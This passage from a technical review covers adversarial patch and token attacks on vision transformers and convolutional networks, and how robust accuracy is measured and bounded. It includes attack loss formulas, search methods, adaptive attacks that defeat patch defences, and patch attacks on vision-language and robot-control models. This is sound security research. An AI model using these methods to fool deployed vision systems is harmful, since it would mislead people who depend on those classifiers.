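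Suppose one of 197 tokens has an attention score 10 higher than all the others, which gives it 99% of the weight and leaves the attacker's token with 0.0045%. Raising the attacker's score by 1 increases its weight to 0.012%, which barely changes the output. Raising it by 10 would give the attacker's token about half the weight, and raising it by 15 would give it 99%. The gradient at the starting point barely reflects the effect of these larger increases.

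The score itself has no such flat region. Attention-Fool takes the scaled dot products $B=QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d_k}$ and maximises the average score that all n queries give to the attacker's key, number $i^*$:

$$L_{kq}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j B_{j\,i^*}$$

A second version uses only the class token's query, since the network's prediction is computed from that token. The attack adds either version to the cross-entropy loss.

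There is one such loss for every head in every layer, and Attention-Fool combines them with a smooth maximum, $\log\sum_i e^{x_i}$. This favours the heads that are easiest to mislead without ignoring the others. A hard maximum, which uses only one head in one layer at a time, was much weaker, leaving ViT-B with 45.5% accuracy instead of 0.1%. Before combining the losses, the attack rescales the queries and keys in each head to an average length of 1. Without that step, ViT-B kept 81.6% accuracy, close to its clean accuracy of 85.0%, probably because the heads with the largest numbers dominated the sum. As with Patch-Fool, a badly balanced attention loss makes the attack weaker than using no attention loss.

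Lovisotto and colleagues tested the two kinds of loss under the same conditions, with the same optimiser and the patch fixed in the top left corner. DeiT-B kept 52.9% accuracy under Patch-Fool's loss and 13.1% under their own class-token loss. Attention-Fool does not choose the patch's position, but an attacker could combine it with any of the rankings above. Moving the patch to the centre barely changed the transformers' results under this loss, except that the DeiT-B model for larger images became somewhat more robust.

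### Searching at random

*Sparse-RS*, by Croce and colleagues, uses no gradients. It keeps a current set of positions and contents, randomly changes one or both, and submits the result to the classifier. It accepts the change only if the loss falls. For an untargeted attack, the loss is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label, so a negative value means the attack has worked. The random changes get smaller over time.

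Every candidate is within the budget, so the search never has to project one back into it. For pixel attacks, each step swaps some of the chosen pixels for others and gives the new ones a random extreme colour, with each channel set to 0 or 1. For patch attacks, each step either moves the patch to a nearby position or repaints a small square inside it.

With a budget of 50 pixels, *Sparse-RS* raised the error rate to 98.2% on VGG and 95.8% on ResNet-50. A version of PGD adapted to sparse budgets reached only 87.0% and 81.2%, even though it had full access to the networks. With 150 pixels, *Sparse-RS* fooled VGG on every image the network had originally classified correctly, after an average of 171 queries. CornerSearch, an earlier and more systematic attack, begins by trying all eight extreme colours at every pixel, which takes 401,408 queries on a 224 by 224 image.

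Random search can be this fast because it doesn't need to find the best pixels. Croce and colleagues prove a bound for a simplified case, a linear classifier with d inputs that are each 0 or 1. If the attacker will accept any k inputs from among the m most useful, the expected number of queries is less than

$$(d-k)\,k\,\frac{\ln k+2}{m-k}$$

With 50,176 inputs and a budget of 50, finding 50 inputs all among the 5,000 most useful takes fewer than 3,000 queries on average. Measuring every input separately would take about 50,000 queries. The proof doesn't apply directly to neural networks, because they are only approximately linear near a given image.

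Gradients are more useful for patches than for pixels. *Sparse-RS* succeeded on 87.8% of images with a 20 by 20 patch on VGG and 79.5% on ResNet-50, while a white-box attack that also optimised the position reached 98.3% and 82.2%. This makes sense because a pixel attack is mostly a choice of positions, whereas a patch has one position and 1,200 colour values to set. A token attack is similar to a patch attack, with one position to choose out of 196 and then 768 values to set. Lovisotto and colleagues tried the patch version of *Sparse-RS* on transformers and concluded that attacks without gradients aren't a viable way to exploit the weakness in attention.

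### Learning the positions with a gradient

Another approach replaces the yes-or-no choice of each position with a score that can change smoothly. Zhong and Liu give every pixel a score alongside its proposed change. At each step, their attack applies only the changes with the highest scores, up to the budget, and uses the gradient to update both the changes and the scores. (Fu and colleagues use a similar method in the sparse variant of Patch-Fool.) A small change in the scores often leaves the same pixels selected, so the search can get stuck. If the selection stays the same for three steps without success, the attack draws new random scores.

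To place patches instead of single pixels, the attack scores every possible position and expands each one it chooses into a full square. It can place several patches at once. Limiting the positions to the token grid would turn this into a K-token attack that updates its choice of tokens as their contents change. Neither Joshi and colleagues' attack nor Patch-Fool updates its choice this way.

Neither gradient attacks nor random search is reliably stronger. Zhong and Liu attacked 20 pixels in each small CIFAR-10 image. One network, trained to resist l2 attacks, kept 12.7% accuracy under random search and 8.5% under the better of their two gradient attacks. The order reversed on a network trained on their own attack. That network kept 81.7% accuracy under the gradient attack but only 61.8% under random search. Testing it only with the attack used in its training would have overstated its robustness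 by about 20 points. Zhong and Liu therefore run both kinds of attack and count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it.

ATOS, an attack by Heshmati and colleagues, searches for a small set of groups that is enough to change the label, rather than fixing the number of tokens or pixels in advance. It keeps the set small by adding a penalty for every group it changes. Earlier work used the same general idea, including *Structured Adversarial Attack* (2018) and *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021), which also caps the change to each value.

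A plain count of the groups would be useless to a gradient method, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as anything in a group changes. ATOS uses a smooth substitute:

$$r_s=\sum_{b}\left(1-\exp\left(-\frac{\sum_{i\in b}\delta_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right)$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to value $i$ and the outer sum runs over the groups. With σ = 10, a group whose squared changes add up to 0.02 costs 0.0001, and one whose squared changes add up to 2 costs 0.01. The penalty is then nearly proportional to squared distance. With σ = 0.02 both groups cost 1, and the penalty is practically a count.

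ATOS starts with a large σ, for which the penalty is convex, and halves it every 200 iterations. The changes can therefore start out spread across the image and gradually concentrate in a few places. Rounding to the 256 colour levels at the end removes tiny leftover changes. If the label still hasn't changed, the attack gives the classification loss more weight and starts again. *σ-zero* (2024) uses a similar method for individual values, with $x^2/(x^2+\sigma)$ as its smooth count.

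On ImageNet, the groups in ATOS are 16 by 16 windows that slide across the image 2 pixels at a time, so they overlap and mostly don't match the token grid. Each pixel away from the image's edges belongs to 64 windows. The penalty favours compact regions because changing a pixel next to one already changed affects at most 8 more windows, while changing a distant pixel affects another 64.

Heshmati and colleagues tested ATOS on 1,000 correctly classified images and changed the predicted label of every one. On ViT-S/16, a small transformer whose tokens are 16 by 16 pixels, ATOS changed 860 pixels on average, about as many as 3.4 tokens contain. GSE, a competing attack, also succeeded every time but changed only 374. In the hardest targeted test, ATOS used fewer pixels than GSE on ResNet-152 (1,957 against 2,953) but not on ViT-S/16.

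The paper also counts how many 8 by 8 windows each attack touched, and by that measure ATOS was more compact than GSE. Those counts need checking, because for ATOS on ViT-S/16 the reported number of windows equals the reported number of changed pixels in both the untargeted and targeted tests, although 860 changed pixels away from the image's edges would touch at least 1,300 windows.

Heshmati and colleagues prove only that ATOS converges to a point where small adjustments no longer help, which may be far from the smallest successful attack. GSE's result shows that 860 pixels was not the minimum on ViT-S/16. Patch-Fool had already reduced another small transformer, DeiT-S, to 6.25% accuracy with a single token of 256 pixels.

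### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Recent patch attacks still tend to choose a region first and optimise its contents afterwards. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) trains a generator network to produce realistic-looking patches against classifiers, including ViT and Swin transformers. It places the patches using Grad-CAM, a gradient-based map of the regions that most support a label, which worked better than placing them in the centre or at random. The patches in its main comparison are 64 by 64 pixels, the area of 16 tokens.

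*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) extends the approach beyond classifiers to models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The attack measures how much attention each word of the instruction gives to each image token, takes the highest value for each image token, and uses the resulting map to choose a window. It then optimises only the pixels inside that window. Patch-Fool ranks tokens similarly, but adds up the attention each one receives from all tokens instead of taking the maximum over words.

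An attacker who sees only a model's final answer has no access to its gradients or attention scores. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) instead ranks regions by masking them one at a time and measuring how much the meaning of the model's text changes. Ranking every token in a 196-token grid this way would take 196 queries. The attack then replaces the most sensitive region with noise, improves the noise using gradients estimated from further queries, and adds more regions until it succeeds.

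Masking measures the effect of a large change directly, unlike the gradient score of Joshi and colleagues, but it still tests each region alone. If a dog's two eyes were in different tokens, hiding either one alone might not change the prediction even if hiding both would, and the ranking would miss the pair. The paper acknowledges that its ranking ignores such interactions, and relies on the later stage, which optimises the selected regions together, to partly compensate. That stage can improve the contents of the selected regions, but it can't recover a pair that the ranking placed too low to be tried.

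## How is robust accuracy computed at a single budget?

An attack on one image either finds a permitted change that makes the classifier wrong or stops without finding one. Robust accuracy combines these outcomes over a whole test set. For a patch budget, Chiang and colleagues define it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X}\;\min_{p\in\mathbb{P},\;l\in\mathbb{L}}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x,p,l))=y\big]$$

Here $A(x,p,l)$ is the image $x$ after the attacker pastes contents $p$ at position $l$, $f$ gives the classifier's answer, and $y$ is the correct label. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The minimum is over all permitted contents and positions, so it equals 1 only if the classifier is correct for all of them. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images. For a K-token attack, $l$ is a set of up to K tokens and $p$ is the colours inside them.

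Because the formula takes the minimum separately for each image, the attacker may design a new patch for each one. Averaging over images before taking the minimum would measure accuracy against a universal patch, meaning one patch used on every image. Suppose there are two images and two permitted patches, and each patch makes the classifier misclassify a different image. Robust accuracy is 0%, but using either patch on both images gives 50% accuracy. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends the per-image version.

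### Upper and lower bounds

For an ordinary network, nobody can compute that minimum exactly. An attack that causes a wrong answer proves that the minimum is 0, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that it is 1, because a better attack might have succeeded. The share of images still classified correctly under attack is the empirical robust accuracy, an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

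A proof works the other way. Some methods can bound a network's output over all permitted changes at once, and if the correct label wins throughout, the minimum is 1. When such a method fails, the image may still be robust, since the bounds may simply be too crude. The share of images with a proof is the certified accuracy, a lower bound. As long as the budget lets the attacker leave the image alone, the order is always

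certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy,

and a sound attack can only bring the empirical figure down towards robust accuracy from above.

Chiang and colleagues measured both bounds for networks that they had trained to be certifiable. With a 5 by 5 patch anywhere on a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image, clean accuracy was 33.9%, empirical accuracy 29.1% and certified accuracy 24.9%. True robust accuracy therefore lies between 24.9% and 29.1%, and the undecided images make up 4.2% of the total. These bounds are approximate, because all three figures are averages over three networks and the empirical one comes from only 400 images. The range is still narrow, but the defence greatly reduced clean accuracy. The same kinds of network without it averaged 66.5% on clean images, though only 0.4% under attack.

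Recent brackets can be much wider. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) retrained two networks so that PatchCleanser could certify more of their answers. With a patch covering 2.4% of the image, certified accuracy was 53.5% for one network and 60.0% for the other. Their accuracy under actual adversarial patches was 80.9% and 85.7%, so the brackets are about 27 and 26 points wide. The upper ends are probably too high, because the patches targeted the networks without the defence.

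### From attacks to a percentage

To compute empirical robust accuracy, a researcher can proceed as follows.

1. Fix the network, the budget and the test images before running any attack.
2. Classify the unaltered images. Any that the network already gets wrong count as failures.
3. Run several attacks on each remaining image, each from several random starts.
4. Check that every altered image is within the budget. If the network mislabels even one of them, count the original image as a failure.
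5. Divide the number of surviving images by the number fixed in step 1.

Step 4 combines the attacks image by image, which is stricter than reporting the lowest accuracy under any single attack. Attacks with similar scores can succeed on different images, as Croce and Hein's aligned and centred patches did. If two attacks each leave 50% accuracy, together they could leave anything from 0% to 50%, depending on how much their successes overlap. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, partly for this reason.

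The attacks should also differ in kind. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out that running PGD alongside a near copy of it adds little, and recommends at least one attack that uses no gradients. It also lists checks on whether an attack is working properly. For example, doubling the number of steps should not make the attack more successful, but enlarging the budget should. If a gradient-free attack beats a white-box gradient attack, something is probably wrong with the gradients.

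Step 4 needs adjusting for a defence that behaves randomly. The researcher has to run the defence many times on each altered image and average the results. A single run can make the defence look too strong, because a strong attack may fail by chance. Counting any error across many runs as a successful attack would make the defence look far too weak. For example, a defence that mislabels an image in 10% of runs even without an attack has an 88% chance of at least one error in 20 runs.

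### Fooling rates and attack success rates

Papers often report how many predictions an attack changed instead of how many stayed correct. If a network labels 80 of 100 images correctly before an attack and 20 of those 80 correctly afterwards, the attack caused 60 new errors and the robust accuracy is 20%.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80/100 | 80% |
| Robust accuracy | 20/100 | 20% |
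| Error rate under attack | 80/100 | 80% |
| Fooling rate | 60/80 | 75% |

An "attack success rate" could be either of the last two, depending on whether it includes images that the network already got wrong. If A is clean accuracy and F is the fooling rate over all originally correct images, robust accuracy is

$$R=A\,(1-F)$$

This conversion is only approximate for Gu and colleagues, because they counted only images that both networks in a comparison had classified correctly. With one adversarial token, they found a fooling rate of 61.5% for DeiT-small and 30.6% for ResNet-50. If DeiT-small had a clean accuracy of 80% and the same fooling rate on all the images it classified correctly, its robust accuracy would be about 31%. The actual figure is probably lower, since images that both networks classify correctly tend to be easier.

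Gu and colleagues averaged each fooling rate over 19,600 images, which is exactly 196 × 100. They also mapped the fooling rate at every token position, so they may have attacked 100 images at each of the 196 positions. If so, 61.5% is an average over positions, and an attacker who could choose the best position for each image would succeed more often.

*Concept-Based Masking* defines "robust accuracy" in yet another way, as accuracy on only the images where the attack fooled the undefended network. The undefended network therefore scores 0% by definition. If a defence corrected 45 of the 60 images that fooled the network in the example above, this measure would give 75%. Accuracy over all 100 images could be anywhere from 45% to 85%, depending on how many of the other 40 the defended network classified correctly.

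### How much the choice of attack matters

Lovisotto and colleagues ran several attacks on the same networks with 1,000 ImageNet images and the same budget, one 16 by 16 token fixed in the top left corner. The table gives the networks' accuracy under each attack.

| Attack | ViT-B | DeiT-B | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 82.0% | 80.6% |
| Random search | 49.8% | 57.3% | 70.8% |
| PGD | 13.5% | 36.0% | 55.1% |
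| PGD with momentum | 3.1% | 16.8% | 49.0% |
| PGD with momentum and class-token attention loss | 0.1% | 13.1% | n/a |

An evaluation that used only random search would have put ViT-B's robust accuracy at about 50%, but a stronger search showed that it was at most 0.1%. The network and the budget were the same, so the whole difference comes from the search method.

Momentum, which has nothing to do with attention, accounts for a surprising amount of this. Instead of following the latest gradient, the attack follows a running average of recent ones, after scaling each to length 1:

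$$m^{(t)}=\beta\,m^{(t-1)}+(1-\beta)\,\frac{\nabla_p^t}{\lVert\nabla_p^t\rVert_2}$$

Adding momentum to PGD lowered ViT-B's accuracy from 13.5% to 3.1%, and adding the attention loss instead lowered it to 2.6%. Either change removed most of the apparent robustness that remained after plain PGD. In the same comparison, Patch-Fool's loss left accuracy at 17.5%, so an attack designed for transformers did worse here than ordinary cross-entropy with a good optimiser.

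The strongest version of the attack varied by network. On DeiT-B, drawing the attention of all tokens to the patch raised accuracy from 16.8% to 19.3%, while targeting only the class token lowered it to 13.1%. On the DeiT-B model for 384 by 384 images, the all-token version was slightly stronger. Counting an image as robust only if the network classified it correctly under every version might lower some of these figures further.

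The comparison between networks also depends on the attack. ResNet-50 leads ViT-B by 21 points under random search and by 46 under PGD with momentum. The ResNet's 49.0% is probably a looser bound than ViT-B's 0.1%. This is because attacks on the ResNet cannot use an attention loss, and Lovisotto and colleagues note that a patch in the centre could do more damage than a patch in the corner to a convolutional network.

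### Two results for ViT-224

In 2021, Joshi and colleagues reported that a transformer they called ViT-224 kept 13.62% accuracy under a one-token attack. *A Few Adversarial Tokens Can Break Vision Transformers*, a later version of the work by Joshi, Akula and colleagues, reported 59.46% for a model of the same name at the same budget.

If a test set is a random sample of n images and the measured accuracy is r, the standard error is

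$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

The true accuracy under that attack will usually lie within two standard errors of the measured accuracy. The 2021 experiment used about 300 images, and the later experiment used 10,000. The 2021 figures fit 301 images exactly, with 267 classified correctly before the attack and 41 after it.

| | 2021 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Images | about 300 | 10,000 |
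| Clean accuracy | 88.70% | 85.03% |
| Accuracy with one token attacked | 13.62% | 59.46% |
| Standard error of the attacked accuracy | 2.0 points | 0.5 points |

The results differ by 45.8 points, more than 20 times their combined standard error of about 2 points, so sampling error can't explain the gap. If the true rate were 59.46% in both experiments, we would expect about 179 of the 301 images to survive, but only 41 did.

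The two experiments may have used different weights, the parameters a network has after training. Both took pretrained models from PyTorch Image Models, a public library, but neither paper identifies the exact set of weights, and "ViT-224" gives only the input size. The clean accuracies differ by 3.7 points, or about 1.8 standard errors, which could easily happen with the same weights and two samples of images, but could also happen with different weights.

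Both versions describe the same attack, which ranks tokens by gradient and then uses gradient ascent to increase the loss. If the later implementation had been weaker against every model, the convolutional networks should also have looked much more robust. But ResNet-101 had 49.5% robust accuracy in 2021, and a variant, ResNet101-D, had 54.53% in the later version, a difference small enough to be chance. Whatever changed seems to have affected the transformer far more.

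One plausible explanation is that the attack's steps shrink when the network is more confident in the correct label. At each of at most 100 steps, the attack adds 0.1 times the gradient to the pixels. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the correct label's score has size 1 − q, where q is the probability the network gives that label, so it falls from 0.1 at q = 0.9 to 0.001 at q = 0.999. The same attack could therefore change the pixels a lot on one set of weights and hardly at all on a more confident set. PGD avoids the problem by using only the gradient's sign. The examples in the later paper fit this explanation, since Joshi and colleagues describe the changes as nearly imperceptible even though the budget allowed any colours. But they also searched for the best attack settings for each model, which should have reduced the problem, and nobody has published a test that would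 separate this explanation from others.

Separate results show that the later attack missed many successful changes. As with ViT-384 in 2021, the sparse attack sometimes lowered accuracy less than the token attack, despite its larger budget. ConvViT-Tiny, a small network that combines convolution with attention, kept 18.35% robust accuracy when the attack could change any 256 pixels and only 4.03% when it had to stay within one token. The sparse attack therefore failed on at least 14% of the images even though a successful change existed within its budget.

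We should therefore read 59.46% as an upper bound that may be very loose. Lovisotto and colleagues took their ViT-B from the same library, and it had almost the same clean accuracy, 85.0%. Its accuracy fell to 13.5% under PGD and 0.1% under the strongest attack, even though the token had to stay in the corner. If ViT-224 has the same weights, its robust accuracy is close to zero when the attacker can choose any token. The comparison with convolutional networks also depends on which figure we use. ViT-224 was 36 points below ResNet-101 in the 2021 results, but 5 points above ResNet101-D in the later results.

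### Attacks that take the defence into account

Many patch defences process the image before classifying it, so a patch optimised for the classifier alone may fail after this processing. An adaptive attack optimises the patch against the classifier and the defence together. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says that tests without an adaptive attack are of very limited use.

Chiang and colleagues demonstrated the difference between attacking a classifier as if it had no defence and attacking it with knowledge of the defence. They tested two defences. Local gradient smoothing darkens pixels where neighbouring values differ sharply, on the assumption that colours change abruptly inside an adversarial patch. Digital watermarking masks dense areas where the loss is unusually sensitive to the pixels. They allowed the patch only in a corner of the image.

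| Defence | Patch | Accuracy, ordinary attack | Accuracy, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradient smoothing | 42 by 42 | 78% | 14% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 60 by 60 | 71% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | 42 by 42 | 56% | 13% |
| Digital watermarking | 60 by 60 | 45% | 5% |

The changes to the attack were simple. For local gradient smoothing, the attack calculated gradients through both the smoothing step and the classifier. The masking in digital watermarking has no useful gradient, so the attack applied the real defence when computing the network's output, but treated the defence as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. This method is called backward pass differentiable approximation.

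In a CIFAR-10 test with a 5 by 5 patch, networks defended by digital watermarking had 45.3% accuracy on clean images but 59.3% under the ordinary attack. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker could always leave the image unchanged, so the 59.3% was an overestimate. Chiang and colleagues explain that the defence always removes something. If there is an adversarial patch, it probably removes that, and otherwise it removes part of the object. The adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 15.6%.

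*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) took this approach to thirteen defences, most of them designed against other kinds of attack. For each defence, the researchers read the paper for reasons it might fail, then built an attack around those reasons. They argue that a claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive test, not that the underlying ideas are worthless.

Adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, still defeat many patch defences. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences for object detectors, which locate and label objects in a scene. They measured average precision, a score that rewards finding the right objects without false alarms. Under ordinary attacks meant to hide people from the detector, the average score was 30.7 without a defence and 76.5 with NutNet, the best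 defence. Adaptive attacks substantially bypassed several of the defences. For instance, an attacker could evade local gradient smoothing by also optimising the patch to be smooth.

PAD, a defence that uses a large segmentation model to find patches, remained largely unaffected. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the model's complexity, which makes it hard to optimise a patch by gradient. They give a similar reason for the resilience of DIFFender, which uses a diffusion model and behaves randomly. But successful patches may still exist within the budget even if they are hard to find. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, so 250 attack steps on one image would take about two hours, and a researcher might well give up too early. The case for the robustness of Zmask and Jedi is more convincing. Zmask looks for extreme activations inside the network and Jedi for high entropy in the image,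 and a patch that suppresses these properties also loses much of its effect.

*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) found the same general pattern with 3D object classifiers, where the passive defences in its comparison performed significantly worse once the attack targeted the classifier and defence together.

### Was STRAP-ViT tested adaptively?

STRAP-ViT, the defence Chattopadhyay and colleagues published in March 2026, is meant to bring accuracy under attack to within 2 to 3% of clean accuracy. After the network converts the image into embeddings, the defence measures how much each embedding's distribution of values differs from that of a clean reference. It then applies a random combination of three transformations to the K embeddings that differ most, with K between 2 and 8. The rest of the network runs as usual.

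On ImageNet, the ViT-Base model with 16-pixel tokens had a clean accuracy of 80.5%. Under a 40 by 40 adversarial patch, its accuracy was 3.6% without the defence and 78.8% with it. Some other drops in accuracy fall outside the 2 to 3% range. Accuracy was 76.1% under a 50 by 50 patch from another attack and 73.4% under five smaller patches. All of these results come from standard attacks, and the threat model describes a patch trained in advance. They correspond to the 78% for local gradient smoothing.

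Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried one adaptive attack, which kept the patch's divergence score below the highest score of any token in the clean image and trained the patch to survive all three transformations. They report that it lowered accuracy by no more than 15% from the clean baseline, but they give no table, number of images, patch size or number of steps. If they mean percentage points for the same model on ImageNet, accuracy could have fallen to 65.5%. Even by their account, the 2 to 3% figure does not hold against an attacker who knows about the defence.

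Other adaptive attacks might do more damage. A 40 by 40 patch touches at least 9 tokens, so a defence that transforms at most 8 leaves some of the patch intact. Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider it sufficient to cover half the patch, but the other half would be 800 pixels, more than the area of three tokens. Patch-Fool needed only four tokens to fool an undefended DeiT-B on almost every image. An attacker could try to make some tokens suspicious enough that the defence transforms them, and put the effective part of the attack in the others. Nobody has reported trying this against STRAP-ViT, so we don't know whether it would work.

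The published results also contain errors. All 24 accuracies listed for the RP2 attack with two, three and four patches are identical to those listed for a different attack, GDPA, with single patches of three sizes. Another entry gives 100.3% for top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses.

The comparison with other defences mixes two kinds of accuracy. STRAP-ViT's 78.8% is the accuracy it kept under one attack that did not take the defence into account. PatchCleanser's 62.1% is a certified accuracy for a 32 by 32 patch, which means that no patch of that size can push its accuracy on those test images below 62.1%.

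## How should robust accuracy be read across budgets?

Each robust accuracy figure applies to a single attack budget. If a classifier keeps 55% accuracy when an attacker may rewrite one token, its accuracy when the attacker may rewrite two could be anything from 0% to 55%. A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the size of the budget. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed such curves for norm balls, to replace accuracies measured at a single radius. Curves for token budgets work the same way, except that they descend in steps because the budget is a whole number of tokens.

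### The smallest budget that breaks each image

For each image there is a smallest number of tokens that an attacker has to rewrite to make the classifier wrong:

$$k^*(x)=\min\{K : f(x')\neq y \text{ for some } x'\in\mathcal{T}_K(x)\}$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_K(x)$ is the set of images that a K-token attacker can make from $x$. If the classifier already mislabels the original, $k^*(x)$ is 0. A K-token attacker can succeed on an image exactly when $k^*(x)$ is at most K, so robust accuracy at K is the share of images whose smallest breaking budget exceeds K:

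$$R(K)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[k^*(x_i)>K\big]$$

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines the curve for norm balls in the same way, but uses the size of the smallest successful change instead of the number of tokens.

Suppose ten test images break at 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 8 tokens. The curve is then:

| Tokens (K) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
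|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 90% | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% |

We can also recover the breaking budgets from the curve. Accuracy falls by 20 points between K = 1 and K = 2, so two of the ten images break at exactly two tokens. The curve doesn't show which images break at each budget, but otherwise it contains the same information as the list.

The average breaking budget is 31/10 = 3.1 tokens. Adding up the robust accuracies on the curve gives the same number: 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 3.1. The two always match because an image that breaks at five tokens counts as correct at five budgets (0, 1, 2, 3 and 4), so it adds 5 to the total before we divide by the number of images.

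A researcher can measure breaking budgets by trying one token, then two, and so on, as Joshi and colleagues did up to 40. For attacks that work at a fixed budget, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests a binary search, which would cover the same range with only about six attacks per image. Scionis and colleagues use minimum-norm attacks, which search directly for the smallest successful change, and keep the smallest one that any attack in their pool finds for each image. Their pool has no patch attacks yet, but the method needs only one distance per image, which could be a number of tokens.

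Any of these methods can miss a successful change, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one.

### Curves that cross

In their later paper, Joshi and colleagues attacked 28 models at five token budgets, using 10,000 ImageNet images. The table gives robust accuracy for six of them. Swin-Base is a transformer that limits attention to windows of the image, and ConvNeXt V2-Large is a convolutional network newer than the ResNets. CLIP ViT-B/16 is a transformer trained to match images with text.

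| Tokens attacked | Swin-Base | ConvNeXt V2-Large | ViT-224 | DeiT3-Large | ResNet101-D | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.11% | 86.89% | 85.03% | 84.62% | 82.10% | 66.83% |
| 1 | 73.11% | 65.45% | 59.46% | 55.27% | 54.53% | 1.48% |
| 2 | 62.33% | 48.29% | 39.95% | 16.07% | 39.62% | 0.14% |
| 5 | 34.48% | 24.15% | 10.46% | 0.33% | 19.28% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 7.81% | 9.63% | 0.70% | 0.02% | 3.17% | 0.01% |
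| 20 | 0.06% | 2.19% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.37% | 0.01% |

(Half of the 28 models end at exactly 0.01%, or one image in 10,000, and no figure is lower, so 0.01% may simply stand for zero.)

Testing only one attack budget can hide a large difference in robustness between models. With one token, the robust accuracies of DeiT3-Large and ResNet101-D differ by 0.74 points, about one standard error. With two tokens, ResNet101-D is ahead by almost 24 points. DeiT3-Large retains 29% of its one-token accuracy when a second token is attacked, compared with 73% for ResNet101-D.

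The ranking of ViT-224 and ResNet101-D reverses more clearly as the budget grows. ViT-224 leads by 5 points with one token, the two are level with two, and ResNet101-D leads by 9 points with five. Swin-Base leads ConvNeXt V2-Large with up to five tokens but trails it with ten.

All of these figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy. The one for ViT-224 is probably very loose, because stronger attacks reduced a similar model's accuracy almost to zero with one token. If a stronger attack lowered the transformers' curves more than the other models' curves, some of the crossings could disappear.

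Robust accuracy curves for norm-ball attacks can cross too. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared four robust training methods on CIFAR-10. At an l-infinity radius of 1/255, ordinary adversarial training (training on attacked images) came first, with 62% robust accuracy. At 8/255 it came last, with 8%, while another method had 27%. They also prove that for any two sets of radii with none in common, one can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier has higher robust accuracy at every radius in the first set and the other does at every radius in the second. Yet 12 of the 22 recent robustness papers they surveyed reported results at only one radius.

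Scionis and colleagues found similar instability in 2026 when they ranked models using AutoAttack at ten radii. Of 20 CIFAR-10 models, 17 moved by at least five places as the l2 radius changed. All ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places under l-infinity.

They also suggest a way to save computation. If an attack that needs little compute already puts a new model's curve below an established model's curve from a more compute-intensive attack, a researcher can reject the new model without running more attacks, which could only lower its curve. This settles the order only for the attacks in the pool, because further attacks could also lower the established model's curve. Proving that ResNet101-D is more robust than DeiT3-Large against two-token attacks would require certifying ResNet101-D on more than 16.07% of the images, so that its lower bound exceeds DeiT3-Large's upper bound.

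### When a larger budget seems to help the classifier

True robust accuracy can't rise with the token budget, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. If measured accuracy rises, the attack at the larger budget has missed changes that worked at a smaller one.

Fu and colleagues' results for the sparse variant of Patch-Fool are an example. In this variant, the attacker may change a fixed share of the image's pixels, but only inside a limited number of tokens. The table gives robust accuracy on 2,500 images when that share is 0.05%.

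| Tokens allowed | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.01% | 68.99% |
| 4 | 47.96% | 65.99% |
| 8 | 43.39% | 65.10% |
| 16 | 39.78% | 67.79% |
| 32 | 38.54% | 65.71% |
| 64 | 40.34% | 65.81% |
| 128 | 44.79% | 68.99% |
| All 196 | 49.20% | 68.39% |

ResNet-50's robust accuracy rises by 10.66 points when the attack budget grows from 32 tokens to all 196. The larger-budget attack therefore failed on more than 260 images where the smaller-budget attack succeeded. True robust accuracy with all tokens allowed is at most 38.54%.

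The last four rows should be identical. A share of 0.05% is 25 pixels, which can lie in at most 25 tokens, so an attacker allowed to use 32 tokens can already choose any 25 pixels in the image. (If the share refers to colour values, the attacker has 75 of them, and at least the last two rows should match.) The whole rise must come from the attack's search. One likely reason is that the attack has to pick its pixels from 8,192 candidates when it may use 32 tokens and from 50,176 when it may use all of them.

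A failing search can also distort conclusions about the models. Fu and colleagues report that when an attack can change 0.5% of the pixels, allowing more tokens soon stops lowering the transformers' accuracy, which then exceeds that of the ResNets. DeiT-S fell to 1.44% with 16 tokens, then rose to 3.57% with all 196. That rise can't be real, because the larger budget includes every 16-token attack. Attacks within the largest budget lowered accuracy to 1.44% for DeiT-S and 0.08% for ResNet-50. The difference is 34 images, and a better search might remove it.

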